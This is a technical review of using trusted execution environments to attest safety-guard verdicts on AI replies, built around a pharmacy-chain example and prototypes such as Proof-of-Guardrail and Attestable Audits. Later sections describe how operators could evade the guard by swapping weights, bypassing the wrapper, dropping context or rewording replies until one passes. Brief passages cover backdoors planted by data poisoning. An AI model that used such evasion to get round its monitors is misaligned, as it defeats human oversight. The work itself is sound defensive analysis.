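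These results concern the messages and rest on some large assumptions. The model assumes that the TDX module, the quoting enclave and the software inside the virtual machine are correct, and it treats the virtual machine and the GPU as one trusted unit. It represents inference as an abstract function that always gives the same output for the same inputs, so it excludes the problem of repeated random runs. All outputs in the model come from that function, so the link between inputs and output is close to true by construction. Tamarin could not detect a bug that made the Python code hash the wrong file.

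### A quote for every verdict, or one attested key

For every input, Jin and colleagues request a fresh attestation that includes a hash of the input and the response. Each verdict therefore has its own hardware signature and needs no other record to support it. But attestation is slow: in the PAL\*M tests, the CPU and GPU evidence together took about three-quarters of a second, longer than a guard like Llama Guard 3 needs to judge a reply.

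The alternative is to create a signing key inside the TEE. When the guard starts, its software generates a key pair, puts a hash of the public key into the report data and obtains one quote. It then signs each verdict with the private key, which never leaves protected memory. Bicakci uses such a key, as do Duddu and He. Duddu and He also hash the weights only once, at start-up, and reuse the result. This avoids repeating a measurement that took about 27 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model in the PAL\*M tests.

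A verdict signed this way depends on an earlier quote. If the software could load a different guard after that quote was made, the quote would not reveal the change, so each signed verdict should include the hash of the weights in use. A thief who copies the key can also forge verdicts for as long as the chain accepts that key. If every verdict needed a fresh quote, an intruder would have to stay inside the machine to forge each one. Replacing the key daily, with a new quote each time, limits the damage from a stolen key.

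Some systems instead attest a key for an encrypted connection, as CENSUS did and as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes for services that relay requests to language models. This protects the chain while it is connected, but gives it no proof to show an auditor later. Both ends of the connection share the keys that authenticate its contents, so the chain could have written the transcript itself.

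Duddu and He also describe a compromise that uses one hardware quote for a whole batch. The software hashes each result, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one remains, the root of a Merkle tree, and obtains a quote for that root. Checking one verdict out of 1,024 on the chain requires that verdict, the quote and ten other hashes (320 bytes). Those hashes reveal nothing about other customers' replies, provided the software mixes a random value (a salt) into each result before hashing it. Without the salt, anyone could guess a short reply and check the guess against its hash. The batch has to fill up before the software can get the quote, so this method suits a weekly audit better than a check before each reply goes out.

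### One signed verdict, field by field

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* specifies a certificate for each inference that contains a timestamp, hashes of the query and the response, a hash of the published list of weight files, the device's identity, the quantization level and the version of the inference engine. A certificate for a guard's verdict needs several more fields. The table below shows an example for the pharmacy chain, using invented values and a guard that reports a score.

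| Field | Example value | What the chain does |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Guard verdict, version 1 | Rejects any other type, so the operator cannot reuse a signature made for another purpose |
| Number | 1,042 | Checks that it also holds number 1,041 |
| Time | October 6, 2026, 14:31:07 UTC | Compares it with its own record of the reply |
| Challenge | 7be2… | Looks for it among the nonces it published that afternoon |
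| Content hash | 9f3c… | Hashes its own copy of the question and the reply |
| Weights hash | 41d8… | Compares it with the hash of the developer's published files |
| Tokenizer hash | c05a… | Compares it with the developer's published tokenizer |
| Adapter | None | Confirms that this is what the contract specifies |
| Policy hash | e6b1… | Hashes the policy text in its contract |
| Precision and decoding | 16-bit; single pass, no sampling | Compares them with the contract |
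| Threshold | 0.5 | Compares it with the contract |
| Score and verdict | 0.27; safe | Confirms that 0.27 is below 0.5 |
| Session quote | 2d77… | Hashes the quote it received that morning, checks the quote itself, and finds the public key's hash in the report data |
| Signature | a94e… | Verifies it over all the fields above with that public key |

The weights hash will be wrong if the operator runs the smaller guard, and the content hash will be wrong if it attaches a "safe" verdict from a different conversation. A threshold of 0.9 would also be visible. The operator's remaining option is to run altered software that writes 41d8… into every verdict regardless of which model is loaded. Such a verdict would have a valid signature and fields that look right, but the altered software would change the measurements in the session quote. The chain can therefore rely on the fields only if it knows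 that the measured program hashes the weights it actually uses and signs the verdict those weights produced.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* reports an experiment that put a hash of an agent's outcome and a fresh nonce into a quote, then presented a forged outcome with the same quote. The standard checking tool rejected the forgery. But the original outcome was synthetic too, and although the quote protected it against later changes, it could not have shown whether a model had produced it. If a model samples at random, a third party cannot determine this by running it again either, because a second run may give a different answer even if nothing was forged.

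The timestamp and content hash fields can cause problems even between honest parties. A virtual machine normally gets the time from its host, which the operator may control, so Bicakci adds a signed timestamp from an independent authority. The content hash won't match if the chain's website has turned straight quotation marks into curly ones. The two companies have to agree on the exact form of the text they hash, or harmless formatting changes like this will cause mismatches.

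### When the weights are secret

Some companies keep their guards' weights private, partly because anyone who has them can test jailbreaks for as long as they like. The chain then can't download the guard and hash it, as it could in the earlier cases. The verdict can still include a hash of the private weights, and the chain can check that Tuesday's hash matches Monday's. A match shows that the same model ran both times, but not what the model is called, who trained it or whether it can recognise a dangerous answer.

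Cryptographic methods leave the same question open. *VRMaaS* (2026) uses mathematical proofs instead of a TEE to verify the computations of private reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training. The provider registers a commitment to its weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. Every proof must use weights that match this commitment, so the provider cannot compute a score with one model and attach the proof to another model's commitment. But someone still has to establish which model the commitment was made from.

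A trusted authority can confirm which model a hash identifies. In the PAL\*M design, the verifier gets its reference values from such an authority. For a guard model with secret weights, this could be an auditor who has inspected the weights under a confidentiality agreement and publishes a statement such as "41d8… is version 3 of this company's guard". The verifier then relies on the auditor to match the hash to the named model, and on the hardware for every later step in the proof.

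The operator can also attest to a model's test score. Chantasantitam and colleagues define a *proof of evaluation*, in which software in a TEE runs a model on a test set and attests to the hashes of the model, the tokenizer, the test set and the resulting score. If an auditor's test shows that the guard with hash 41d8… catches 90% of dangerous replies, each verdict with that hash comes from the guard that was tested. The definition does not mention a policy or a threshold, but for a guard both would have to be the same in the test as in daily use. The operator should also commit to the hash before it sees the test questions, because otherwise it could train a guard on them.

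Policies and thresholds may be secret too, and they need more care than weights. In Duddu and He's scheme, the owner of a private prompt publishes a commitment to it, and a verifier can check later attestations against that commitment. Their claim that hashes of private values reveal nothing about those values is true in practice for 16 gigabytes of weights. But a threshold with two decimals has only 101 possible values from 0 to 1, and anyone can hash them all to find the match. To prevent this, the owner has to add a long random salt before hashing and disclose the salt only to an auditor.

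### A grant agency with a hidden model

Bicakci considers secret weights in a different setting, where a public agency uses a language model to help score research proposals. If applicants knew the model and its scoring rubric, they could write for the model instead of doing better science, so the agency keeps both hidden. A rejected applicant may still appeal, and an auditor then has to establish that the agency used the model and rubric it had adopted.

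When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a manifest listing the hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software. It publishes the manifest in a transparency log, a public record in which others can detect deletions and alterations. Because the agency does this before the first proposal arrives, it cannot later swap in another rubric and claim that it was always the official one.

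Each proposal then goes through the following steps:

1. Software outside the TEE hashes the original file. It strips out metadata and invisible text, where an applicant might have hidden instructions to the model, and hashes the cleaned version.
2. The TEE checks the cleaned version against the logged hash, adds the prompt and the rubric, and hashes the complete input.
3. The model scores the proposal, and the TEE hashes the output.
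4. A key created for that session signs a bundle with all of these hashes, the measurement, the attestation report, a timestamp and the output itself.

An auditor checks the hardware signature and compares the measurement with the manifest. The auditor also confirms that the output and the original file match their hashes and that the timestamp predates the dispute. These checks don't require the weights or the rubric.

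Bicakci presents this as a design and reports no implementation. The cleaning step is the weakest part because it runs outside the TEE. If the agency's software dropped two pages of a proposal, the original file would still match its hash, the model would score the shortened text, and all five checks would pass. In the security analysis, Bicakci expects an auditor to confirm that the cleaning followed the agency's policy, which in practice means rerunning it on the original file and comparing the result with the second hash. The pharmacy chain would need the same precaution if its operator shortened or reformatted replies before they reached the guard.

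The manifest is the other weak point. If the agency alone decides what goes into it, the agency can register a poor model as the approved one, and every bundle will still pass verification. Bicakci would prefer an independent custodian, such as a regulator or a standards body, but leaves open how to set one up.

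## Prototypes that attest a reviewer and their results

Bicakci's grant reviewer is only a design, but Jin and colleagues built their system, Proof-of-Guardrail, and tested it with a working agent. An agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks. Proof-of-Guardrail runs the agent and a guardrail in the same TEE and gives users a hardware-signed document about a reply, which is close to what the pharmacy chain wants.

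### A public wrapper and a private agent

The design separates a public wrapper program from the agent, which includes instructions its developer wants to keep secret. The wrapper contains the guardrail, its settings and the code that requests attestations. The operator starts an AWS Nitro enclave from an image of the wrapper, and AWS's virtualization system measures that image. The wrapper loads the agent only after this measurement, so the developer can change the agent without changing the measurement. Users can compute the expected measurement from the published code.

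For each message $x$, the wrapper $f$ runs the private agent $s$ under the guardrail and gets a reply $r$. It then requests an attestation document and supplies a commitment $d$ to go in it:

$$r = f(x, s), \qquad d = \text{Hash}(x, r)$$

AWS signs the document, which contains $d$ and the measurement of $f$. A user who checks the signature, $d$ and the measurement knows that $f$ produced $r$ in answer to $x$. The user can conclude that the guardrail reviewed $r$ only if the source code of $f$ sends every reply through the guardrail and never requests an attestation for anything else.

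The prototype supervises OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools. A small proxy server inside the enclave connects OpenClaw to its language model, GPT-5.1. The start-up script lets OpenClaw reach a language model only through this proxy, so the guardrail can inspect every message, tool call and reply. The proxy doesn't stream replies word by word, which makes it simpler to review each one before release.

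Jin and colleagues also put the agent on Telegram, where users can ask it to attest an answer. In their example, someone asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token. The agent advises against it and adds a short summary that includes the line "tee_verified: true". Any bot could print that line without a TEE. The evidence is in the full attestation document, which the user gets by sending a special command.

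The Telegram version hashes only the reply, not the user's message, so an operator could present a genuine attestation for "Yes, that's fine" under a different question. The attestation document has a timestamp that might expose this, but the verification steps on Jin and colleagues' project page don't include checking it. To verify the software, users following those steps compare only the hash of the application code. Replacing the enclave's kernel would leave that hash unchanged, so a cautious user would also compare the hash of the whole image, which is in the same document.

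### What the tampering tests show

Jin and colleagues simulated three attacks. They changed a line of the guardrail's code, and the measurement failed to match in 10 of 10 trials. They changed a random byte of the attestation document, which invalidated the signature in 100 of 100 trials. They also changed the reply after the enclave attested it, and its hash failed to match in 100 of 100 trials.

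They present the tests as a check on their implementation. That is a good reason to run them, because a verification script that didn't compare the hashes would accept anything. But the results follow almost automatically from how hashes and signatures work, so repeating a test 100 times adds little. Sahara AI, the company behind the project, accurately writes that "Every simulated attack was caught", but a determined operator would know that these three attacks fail and would try something else.

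Such an operator would want a genuine attestation for a reply that the guardrail never reviewed. The private agent is an obvious way to get one, since outsiders can't inspect it. In the Telegram version, the agent passes its intended reply to an attestation server inside the enclave. The server obtains a signed document for whatever text it receives. That text normally comes from the language model, so it has gone through the guarded proxy. But an agent that could run its own commands inside the enclave might send the server some other text. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent could bypass the guardrail, and they suggest restricting the private part to prompts and other material that can't execute. None of their three tests used a hostile agent.

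Audits of real systems find other kinds of weakness. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's audit of a TEE service that Meta built for WhatsApp. Before the audit, the server's attestation report contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the client, so an attacker who broke into a TEE once could save the report and the connection keys and reuse them indefinitely. Changing random bytes would not have revealed this flaw, because the attacker would be presenting a genuine, unaltered report.

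### The guard behind an outside API

Proof-of-Guardrail's most important limit for the pharmacy chain is that the guard's weights never enter the enclave. The wrapper sends each text to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies that host models, and requests Llama Guard 3 8B. The attestation proves that the measured code made this request and handled the answer as its source code specifies, but not which weights produced the answer.

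Jin and colleagues recommend checking the server's certificate, which would let the wrapper verify that it had reached the real OpenRouter. But the certificate only identifies the server, which could still pass the request to a smaller guard or a quantized copy. Jin and colleagues leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust the outside services. The pharmacy chain would no longer have to trust its operator about the guard call, but it would have to trust OpenRouter and whichever company hosted the guard, and it has no contract with either.

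The enclave boundary also matters for privacy. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives the example of a user who runs OpenClaw in a Nitro enclave and verifies the exact image. The agent sends its prompts to Anthropic's Claude, which runs outside the enclave, so Anthropic can read them even though the enclave works as intended.

An outside guard also lets the operator interfere, because the enclave's network traffic passes through the operator's machine, which can block calls to the guard. If the measured code released replies when the guard returned no verdict, the operator could disable the review without changing any code. The chain would therefore have to include a check that the wrapper withholds a reply when it gets no verdict.

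The attestation can identify the guard's weights only if the guard itself runs in a TEE. The operator could load it into the same enclave, where the measured code would hash the weights and reject any that didn't match. But the 16-bit weights alone would fill the 16 gigabytes of memory on the server Jin and colleagues rented, so the operator would need a larger machine or a quantized guard. Nitro enclaves also can't use a GPU.

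The other option is to run the guard on a second server with a confidential virtual machine and a confidential GPU. The wrapper would send that server a nonce, check its CPU and GPU evidence, and compare the hash of the guard's weights with the expected hash in the wrapper's own code. It would then accept only verdicts signed with the guard's attested key. The chain could verify all this from the enclave's measurement, which covers both the code for these checks and the expected hash. The wrapper should also include a hash of the guard's signed verdict in its commitment, so that an auditor can re-examine the evidence if, for example, Intel later announces a flaw in the firmware on the guard's server.

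Parts of this second route are already on the market. Phala's *GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter* announces models that run on confidential GPUs and are available through OpenRouter, the service Jin and colleagues used. Even with such a host, the wrapper would still have to obtain and check the host's evidence.

### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the weights inside the TEE from the start. It addresses the case where a model developer won't reveal its weights and an auditor won't reveal its test questions. Both parties use a TEE on a third party's machine, and the system works in up to three stages.

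1. Preparation, which is optional. The developer sends an encrypted model to a TEE, which quantizes it and attests to the hashes of the original and the smaller copy.
2. Audit. A fresh TEE creates a key pair and attests to the public key. The developer uses that key to send the encrypted model, and the auditor uses it to send the encrypted audit code and test data. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area from which hostile code in the model or the audit can't affect the rest of the TEE. It publishes one overall score with an attestation in a transparency log, then shuts down.
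3. Use. Another TEE downloads the audit's attestation from the log and includes it in its own. The developer loads the model again, and the TEE stops if the hash doesn't match. For each prompt, the user receives the answer and an attestation that links the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

Users can therefore verify that an answer came from the model that received the published score. They can also take a bad answer to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could show in court that the car's model had passed its audit.

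This system attests a chat model that has passed a test and doesn't involve a guard. But if the developer loaded a guard as the model, the attestation from the third stage would be a signed verdict that also includes the guard's test score. The pharmacy chain would learn which weights judged a reply and how well they did on an auditor's questions. It would still have no proof that the operator withheld the replies the guard flagged.

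According to the paper's text, the audit attestation binds the score to the hashes of the model and the audit. In the pseudocode, however, the attested data include the two hashes but not the score, which the TEE publishes separately. If a programmer followed the pseudocode literally, someone could alter the score.

Schnabl and colleagues intend the optional quantization stage to let a developer audit a smaller copy of the model and deploy the full one, using the copy's score as an approximation of the full model's score. For a guard, a contract could avoid this approximation by requiring the operator to deploy the same copy that the auditor tested.

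### What the audit prototype measured

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with as many parameters as the pharmacy chain's guard, in an AWS Nitro enclave. They quantized it to 4 bits per weight. They sent the model to the enclave after starting the enclave, and the transfer took up to two minutes. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: XSum for summaries, MMLU for multiple-choice knowledge questions, and ToxicChat for responses to toxic prompts. They compared the enclave with two ordinary CPU setups and an ordinary GPU.

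| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 CPU cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, NVIDIA L40S GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

On the same number of cores, the enclave reduced speed by only about 10%. It more than doubled the cost because it needed a larger rented machine but used only half of the machine's cores. The GPU was about 110 times faster than the enclave, mostly because the enclave ran on a CPU.

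The enclave prototype costs about 48 times as much as GPU inference ($5.80 against $0.12). The paper's introduction and conclusion give the figure as 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the four-core setup without an enclave, which costs $2.61.

All three CPU setups ran the same quantized model, and their MMLU scores ranged from 48.6% to 52.6%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute such differences to random sampling in the model's answers. A developer can't secretly repeat the audit and pick the best score, because each run uses a new key and the auditor has to send the encrypted test again.

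Schnabl and colleagues expected an implementation on confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, but a more recent measurement suggests that it can be much lower. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI services in TEEs, built a system for auditing models on confidential GPUs with the think tank Pour Demain. Tinfoil measured an overhead of 33.1% with the model-serving software in eager mode, which sends the GPU one operation at a time instead of a prepared batch. The audit tool used this mode because it had to hook into the model's layers as they ran. Tinfoil expects that running only the hooked layers in eager mode would reduce the overhead, but hasn't tried it yet.

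### Where the idea came from

Proof-of-Guardrail takes its notation for attesting a program from *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), which deals with model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model's training data, test scores and limitations. Readers normally have to take these descriptions on trust. In *Laminator*, a program inside an Intel SGX enclave computes an entry for a model card, and the hardware attests to the result. Separate enclaves cover the training data, the training run, the test scores and individual uses of the model.

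Duddu and colleagues introduced the inference card for individual uses of a model. It contains the hashes of the model, the input and the output, which are the core of an attested verdict. They pointed out that the card means little unless the reader knows how good the model is, so they linked it to an attested test score, much as Attestable Audits did a year later.

Laminator's verifier also has a list that matches each approved program's measurement to the kind of statement the program may make, so an enclave approved for measuring accuracy can't produce an acceptable statement about a single output. Like Duddu and He's later system, Laminator guards against swapped files by hashing the copy it holds in memory.

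The test models were small. The largest, an image classifier, had 14.7 million parameters, and the pharmacy chain's guard has more than 500 times as many. Duddu and colleagues expected attestation to add little overhead to training or testing a model, but made an exception for single inferences, which may take the model very little time. Three of the four authors later adapted the approach to language models in PAL\*M.

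### Services and open-source projects

Moderation inside TEEs predates all of these prototypes. *SoK* (2023), a survey of content moderation for encrypted messaging, found that 77% of the TEE-based proposals it covered mentioned attestation as a way to provide transparency. In all but one of those, only the server could have verified the attestation. The pharmacy chain is on the client's side, so it needs attestation that the client can verify.

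Of the open-source projects, difflabai's *confidential-safety* most closely matches the chain's requirements. Its README describes a service for companies that run language models in TEEs and can't see what their users write. Classifiers inside the TEE check each prompt, and a gate allows or blocks it. Classifiers also check the model's reply, and a second gate can block it or remove parts of it. The policy file is in the measured image, each classifier signs its verdict with a key held in a TEE, and any failure blocks the request.

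As described, this project covers enforcement better than Attestable Audits or Laminator, because the same measured image reviews the reply and decides whether to release it. But the repository has only three commits and no published release, and the README includes no test results, speed measurements or examples of services that use it. Its claims that no request can bypass the checks and that user content leaves the TEE only in replies to the user are design goals until someone tests them.

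The exported verdict would also be a poor fit for the pharmacy chain. It contains an identifier, a risk category, the action taken, the policy version and a time, but no hash of the reply, so the chain couldn't tell which reply a verdict belonged to. difflabai includes a content hash only in a separate encrypted report about suspected child sexual abuse material. The README mentions a classifier manifest that anyone can request along with the TDX quote, but doesn't specify whether the manifest lists hashes of the classifiers' weights.

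Jin and colleagues' code is also public, under the name ClawGuard. Sahara AI's *ClawGuard* describes the same arrangement, in which the agent and the guardrail code run in one TEE and a layer intercepts every call to a language model.

Commercial services mostly attest general-purpose inference. RedPill handles requests for more than 250 models inside a TDX gateway, but only the models hosted by its partner Phala also run on confidential GPUs. The rest have the same gap as Proof-of-Guardrail, because a measured program calls an unattested model. Even for the Phala models, RedPill advertises a hash of the exact model version but tells customers they must trust Phala for "model deployment integrity".

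Phala issues signed receipts for individual requests and documents their limits. A receipt that passes all its checks links one exchange to a genuine gateway and to a verified session with the server that ran the model. How much the evidence covers beyond the gateway varies by provider. Unless the customer has a list of approved gateway software from an independent source, the receipt doesn't show that anyone has reviewed that software. A guard is a language model, so an operator could run one on such a service and keep the receipts. Each receipt would amount to a signed verdict if the provider's evidence covered the weights.

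Other services and projects offer less. AntSeed, a marketplace for AI services, attests that a seller uses genuine isolated hardware but acknowledges that no key inside the hardware signs individual responses yet. EphemeralML, a project listed in the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, loads models inside TEEs and returns signed receipts. In February 2026 it had no stars or forks on GitHub, and its description doesn't mention moderation. OpenAI's Sai Deep Tetali has argued for combining guardrails with confidential computing and attestation, but the abstract of his talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, presents this as an exploration and announces no product.

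None of these services documents a signed moderation verdict from a guard model whose weights it has attested. The table compares the systems that come closest. The entries for confidential-safety report what difflabai claims.

| System | Wrapper code | Weights | Input | Verdict | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail, by Jin and colleagues | Yes | No; the guard runs behind an outside API | Yes, except in the Telegram version | Not separately; the hash covers the released reply | Yes, if the private agent can't bypass the wrapper |
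| Attestable Audits, by Schnabl and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the audited model is a guard | No |
| Laminator, by Duddu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model is a guard | No |
| confidential-safety, by difflabai | Yes | Unclear; a classifier manifest | Not in the exported verdict | Yes | Yes; failures block the request |
| Receipts from Phala | Yes, for the gateway | Depends on the provider | Yes | Yes, if the model is a guard | No |

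## What a valid proof does not show

Suppose the pharmacy chain's operator combines the best parts of these prototypes, so that the measured software hashes the guard's weights, its policy and each text, and signs every verdict with an attested key. Suppose also that the chips work as their makers promise and the software image has no bugs or hidden functions. If every check succeeds, the chain knows that the guard with hash 41d8… labelled a particular text "safe". It doesn't know whether the text was safe, whether the customer saw the same text, or how many other texts the operator tried first.

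### How often the guard is wrong

Jin and colleagues tested the guard in their prototype, Llama Guard 3 8B, on examples from ToxicChat. It flagged 54% of the unsafe texts (recall 0.54), and 59% of the texts it flagged were unsafe (precision 0.59). Its F1 score was 0.56. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

How far the chain can trust a "safe" label depends on how many of the assistant's replies are harmful. Suppose 1 in 100 is harmful, and the guard makes errors at the same rates as in Jin and colleagues' test, where it flagged 11% of the safe texts. Out of 10,000 replies, it would pass 46 of the 100 harmful ones and flag 1,089 harmless ones. Only about one "safe" verdict in 190 would be wrong, but nearly half of the harmful replies would come with a valid proof that the guard had passed them.

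The share of unsafe texts in a test set also affects F1 scores. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) gives Llama Guard 3 8B an F1 score of only 0.30 on ToxicChat, and this share may explain much of the gap from Jin and colleagues' result. Their figures imply that about 23% of their examples were unsafe. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, puts the share in ToxicChat's test set at roughly 7%. At 7%, Jin and colleagues' error rates would give an F1 score of about 0.36. A contract that sets a minimum accuracy should therefore name the test set and state the recall and the false-alarm rate separately.

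Some newer guards do better. *RealGuard* (2026), which also presents its own guard, tested established guards on five sets of chat replies. The table shows F1 scores for all five sets combined and for the two sets where these guards scored lowest and highest.

| Guard | All five sets, weighted by size | SafeRLHF (lowest) | XSTest (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 65.1 | 44.9 | 90.4 |
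| Llama Guard 4 12B | 64.4 | 43.7 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict mode | 79.2 | 66.7 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 81.3 | 70.9 | 92.1 |

Llama Guard 3 caught 53.6% of the harmful replies, almost exactly the recall that Jin and colleagues found. Which guard the contract names matters far more than a secret swap between the two sizes of Qwen3Guard. If the contract named Llama Guard 3 instead of the larger Qwen3Guard, the chain would lose 16 points, but every attestation would still be valid.

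Llama Guard has low recall, but it rarely flags harmless text. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Llama Guard was right 94.8% of the time on PHTest, a test of needless refusals. Artificial Analysis concludes that no guard is best for every product, because products differ in how serious a missed harm or a needless block is. For clinical tools, it recommends high recall on the harms specific to that field.

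General benchmarks are weak evidence of recall on medicines. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested guards on specialised subjects. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless texts, Llama Guard 3 caught 48% of harmful responses on average, ranging from 37% to 67% by subject. Allowing false alarms on 5% raised the average to 65%. Artificial Analysis tested 7,232 user prompts and no replies, so its results are only indirect evidence on the chain's question about replies.

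Results vary even more for guards that also handle images, sound or video. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), the average recall of fifteen such guards was 0.39 on one test set and 0.91 on another. On CipherChat, a text set, five of the guards caught nothing and two caught everything.

An attested test score, like those of Schnabl and colleagues, is a partial remedy. It shows how the guard performed on the test questions, but not how well those questions represent what pharmacy customers ask.

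The operator could also run a second model that estimates whether each verdict is correct. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested this on security guardrails, using kinds of data that the second model had not seen. When the second model learned from examples in its prompt, its estimates were right 10 to 26 percentage points more often than the assumption that every verdict is correct. The gain was generally smaller for more accurate guardrails. The TEE could sign this estimate along with the verdict, but the estimate can also be wrong.

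### Flaws in the attested weights

A hash identifies a set of weights, including any flaws they acquired in training. The most worrying flaw is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Earlier research reviewed in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) found that attackers could plant a backdoor in a language model by changing only 0.01% of the examples in a web-scale training set, and that some backdoors survived extensive further training. If the published guard has a backdoor, the attestation will still be valid, because the backdoored weights match the published hash.

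As *Laminator* proposes, a developer could also attest to the training run, linking the weights to the hash of a particular dataset. Somebody would still have to inspect the dataset, and one bad example in 10,000 is easy to miss.

Even a guard with no backdoor has weak points, and an operator that holds a public guard can study them indefinitely. Jin and colleagues describe a financial news agent whose developer has learned to get misleading advice past the guardrail, and which still presents a valid proof with every answer. Secret weights make such study harder, but the chain then depends on a trusted auditor to identify the model. Jin and colleagues instead advise verifiers to require a guardrail that the research community considers best practice, based on shared benchmarks and testers' attempts to defeat it, but a dishonest operator can download and study that guardrail too.

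### Incomplete and false inputs

The content hash in a verdict commits to the bytes the guard received. Suppose a customer mentions in her first message that she takes a blood thinner. Ten messages later she asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache, and the assistant replies, "Yes, that's fine." A guard that receives only the last question and the reply will probably pass it. The verdict is genuine and the hash matches, but the guard never received the sentence that made the reply dangerous.

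To prevent this, the operator can give the guard the whole conversation and include all of it in the hash. The chain then recomputes the hash from its own transcript. If only the operator keeps a transcript, the operator can delete the first message from both that transcript and the guard's input, and the hashes will still match.

Duddu and He's software hashes and signs each party's input separately, and every later attestation builds on those signatures. The attestations prove that the computation used exactly the inputs they list, but not that the lists are complete. The customer's app could provide evidence of completeness by hashing each message before sending it and keeping the hashes. If the operator dropped a message, its hash would be in the app but not in the verdict. This check works only if someone other than the operator controls the app.

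Even a whole conversation may not be enough to detect harmful intent. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that harmful intentions often become clear only when someone views several interactions together, and that bad actors may coordinate across accounts. For customers whose data it doesn't keep, OpenAI's existing safety systems judge each interaction separately. OpenAI is now testing a service that looks for patterns across related interactions. An attested guard could also receive a customer's full history, and the verdict could commit to that history. But the chain can't use a hash to check whether a conversation is missing or whether the same person has a second account.

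The published text can also differ from the reviewed text. The pharmacy chain can detect this by hashing its copy of the reply. Readers of a public web page could do the same, but few will, so a publisher could have the guard review a careful draft of a leaflet and then post another version. A browser extension could compare the hashes automatically for readers who install it. Even with Duddu and He's monitor, which judges only attested text, an operator could obtain a verdict on a genuine reply and send the customer something else.

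An AI agent's guardrail evaluates a description of an action, and the program that carries out the action may do something different. For example, a tool called "preview order" may place the order. A wrapper like Jin and colleagues' can make sure that the call the guardrail reviews is the one that gets sent, but it can't control what the receiving program does.

### Showing only the favourable verdict

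An operator that wants a "safe" label for a harmful reply can reword the reply, submit each version and show the chain only the version that passed. Let $R$ be the guard's recall and $k$ the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one "safe" label is

$$P = 1 - R^k$$

Llama Guard 3 has a recall of 0.54, so a single attempt succeeds 46% of the time. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.54^3$, or about 84%. A guard with a recall of 0.9 would still pass at least one of three attempts 27% of the time, and at least one of ten 65% of the time.

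Real attempts are not independent. With fixed decoding settings, the operator gains nothing by resubmitting the same text and has to reword it. A guard that flags one version of a reply will often flag the next because the two are similar, which lowers the operator's chances. But an operator that learns from each rejection may do better than the formula predicts.

Many assistants could reasonably, and without bad intent, respond to a blocked reply by writing and submitting another. If each new reply is as harmful as the last and the system stops after three, a guard with 54% recall blocks all three only 16% of the time, so a harmful answer gets through the other 84%.

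The operator may also choose among guards, policies and thresholds. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) discusses a similar problem for a design in which a TEE audits a developer's secret source code and signs the results. The developer may run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. A verdict shows only the results of one audit in one configuration. Imamura therefore advises relying parties to prescribe the configuration instead of accepting whatever verdicts the developer presents. In the pharmacy case, the contract can fix the weights, policy and threshold, so that the operator can choose only the text.

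### What a log of all verdicts adds

Numbering verdicts makes it harder to hide failed attempts, but a simple counter in the guard's memory has two weaknesses. The operator can withhold the newest verdicts, such as number 1,043, because the chain has no record that they exist. The operator can also shut the guard down after a few failures and restart it from a saved state in which the counter still stands at 1,042.

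*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) solves both problems for a different purpose. Its system, CORDE, lets user data leave a confidential virtual machine only after a log has recorded what is leaving, who will receive it and why. The log runs in separate TEEs, on three machines in the prototype, and gives each user's records consecutive numbers. When a user asks for the records, the log signs the latest number together with a random number from the user. The user then checks that every record from 1 to the latest is there. A log of verdicts could work the same way, and restarting the guard would not reset the log's count.

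The operator could also run two logs, record its failed attempts in one, and show the chain only the other. Both logs would pass attestation because they run the same software. CORDE therefore gives each log its own key pair. Each machine that runs the AI model uses one fixed log and reports that log's public key to users. The chain would accept verdicts only from guards that report the public key of the log it reads.

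These checks can't force the operator to keep the log available. If too many of the log's machines fail at once, the records may become unreadable, and users may be unable to tell an accident from deliberate destruction. Shiina and colleagues assume that a provider will avoid visible failures because they damage users' trust. That assumption may not hold for an operator that wants to hide one very damaging verdict.

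The log records only the reviews that were requested. If a reply skips the guard, the log has no verdict for it and no gap in the numbering. The chain can discover the omission only by comparing the log with its own records. If it received 10,000 replies and the log has 9,400 verdicts, at least 600 replies went unreviewed. Shiina and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their own test, matching all 13,402 requests recorded on the receiving server to entries in the log.

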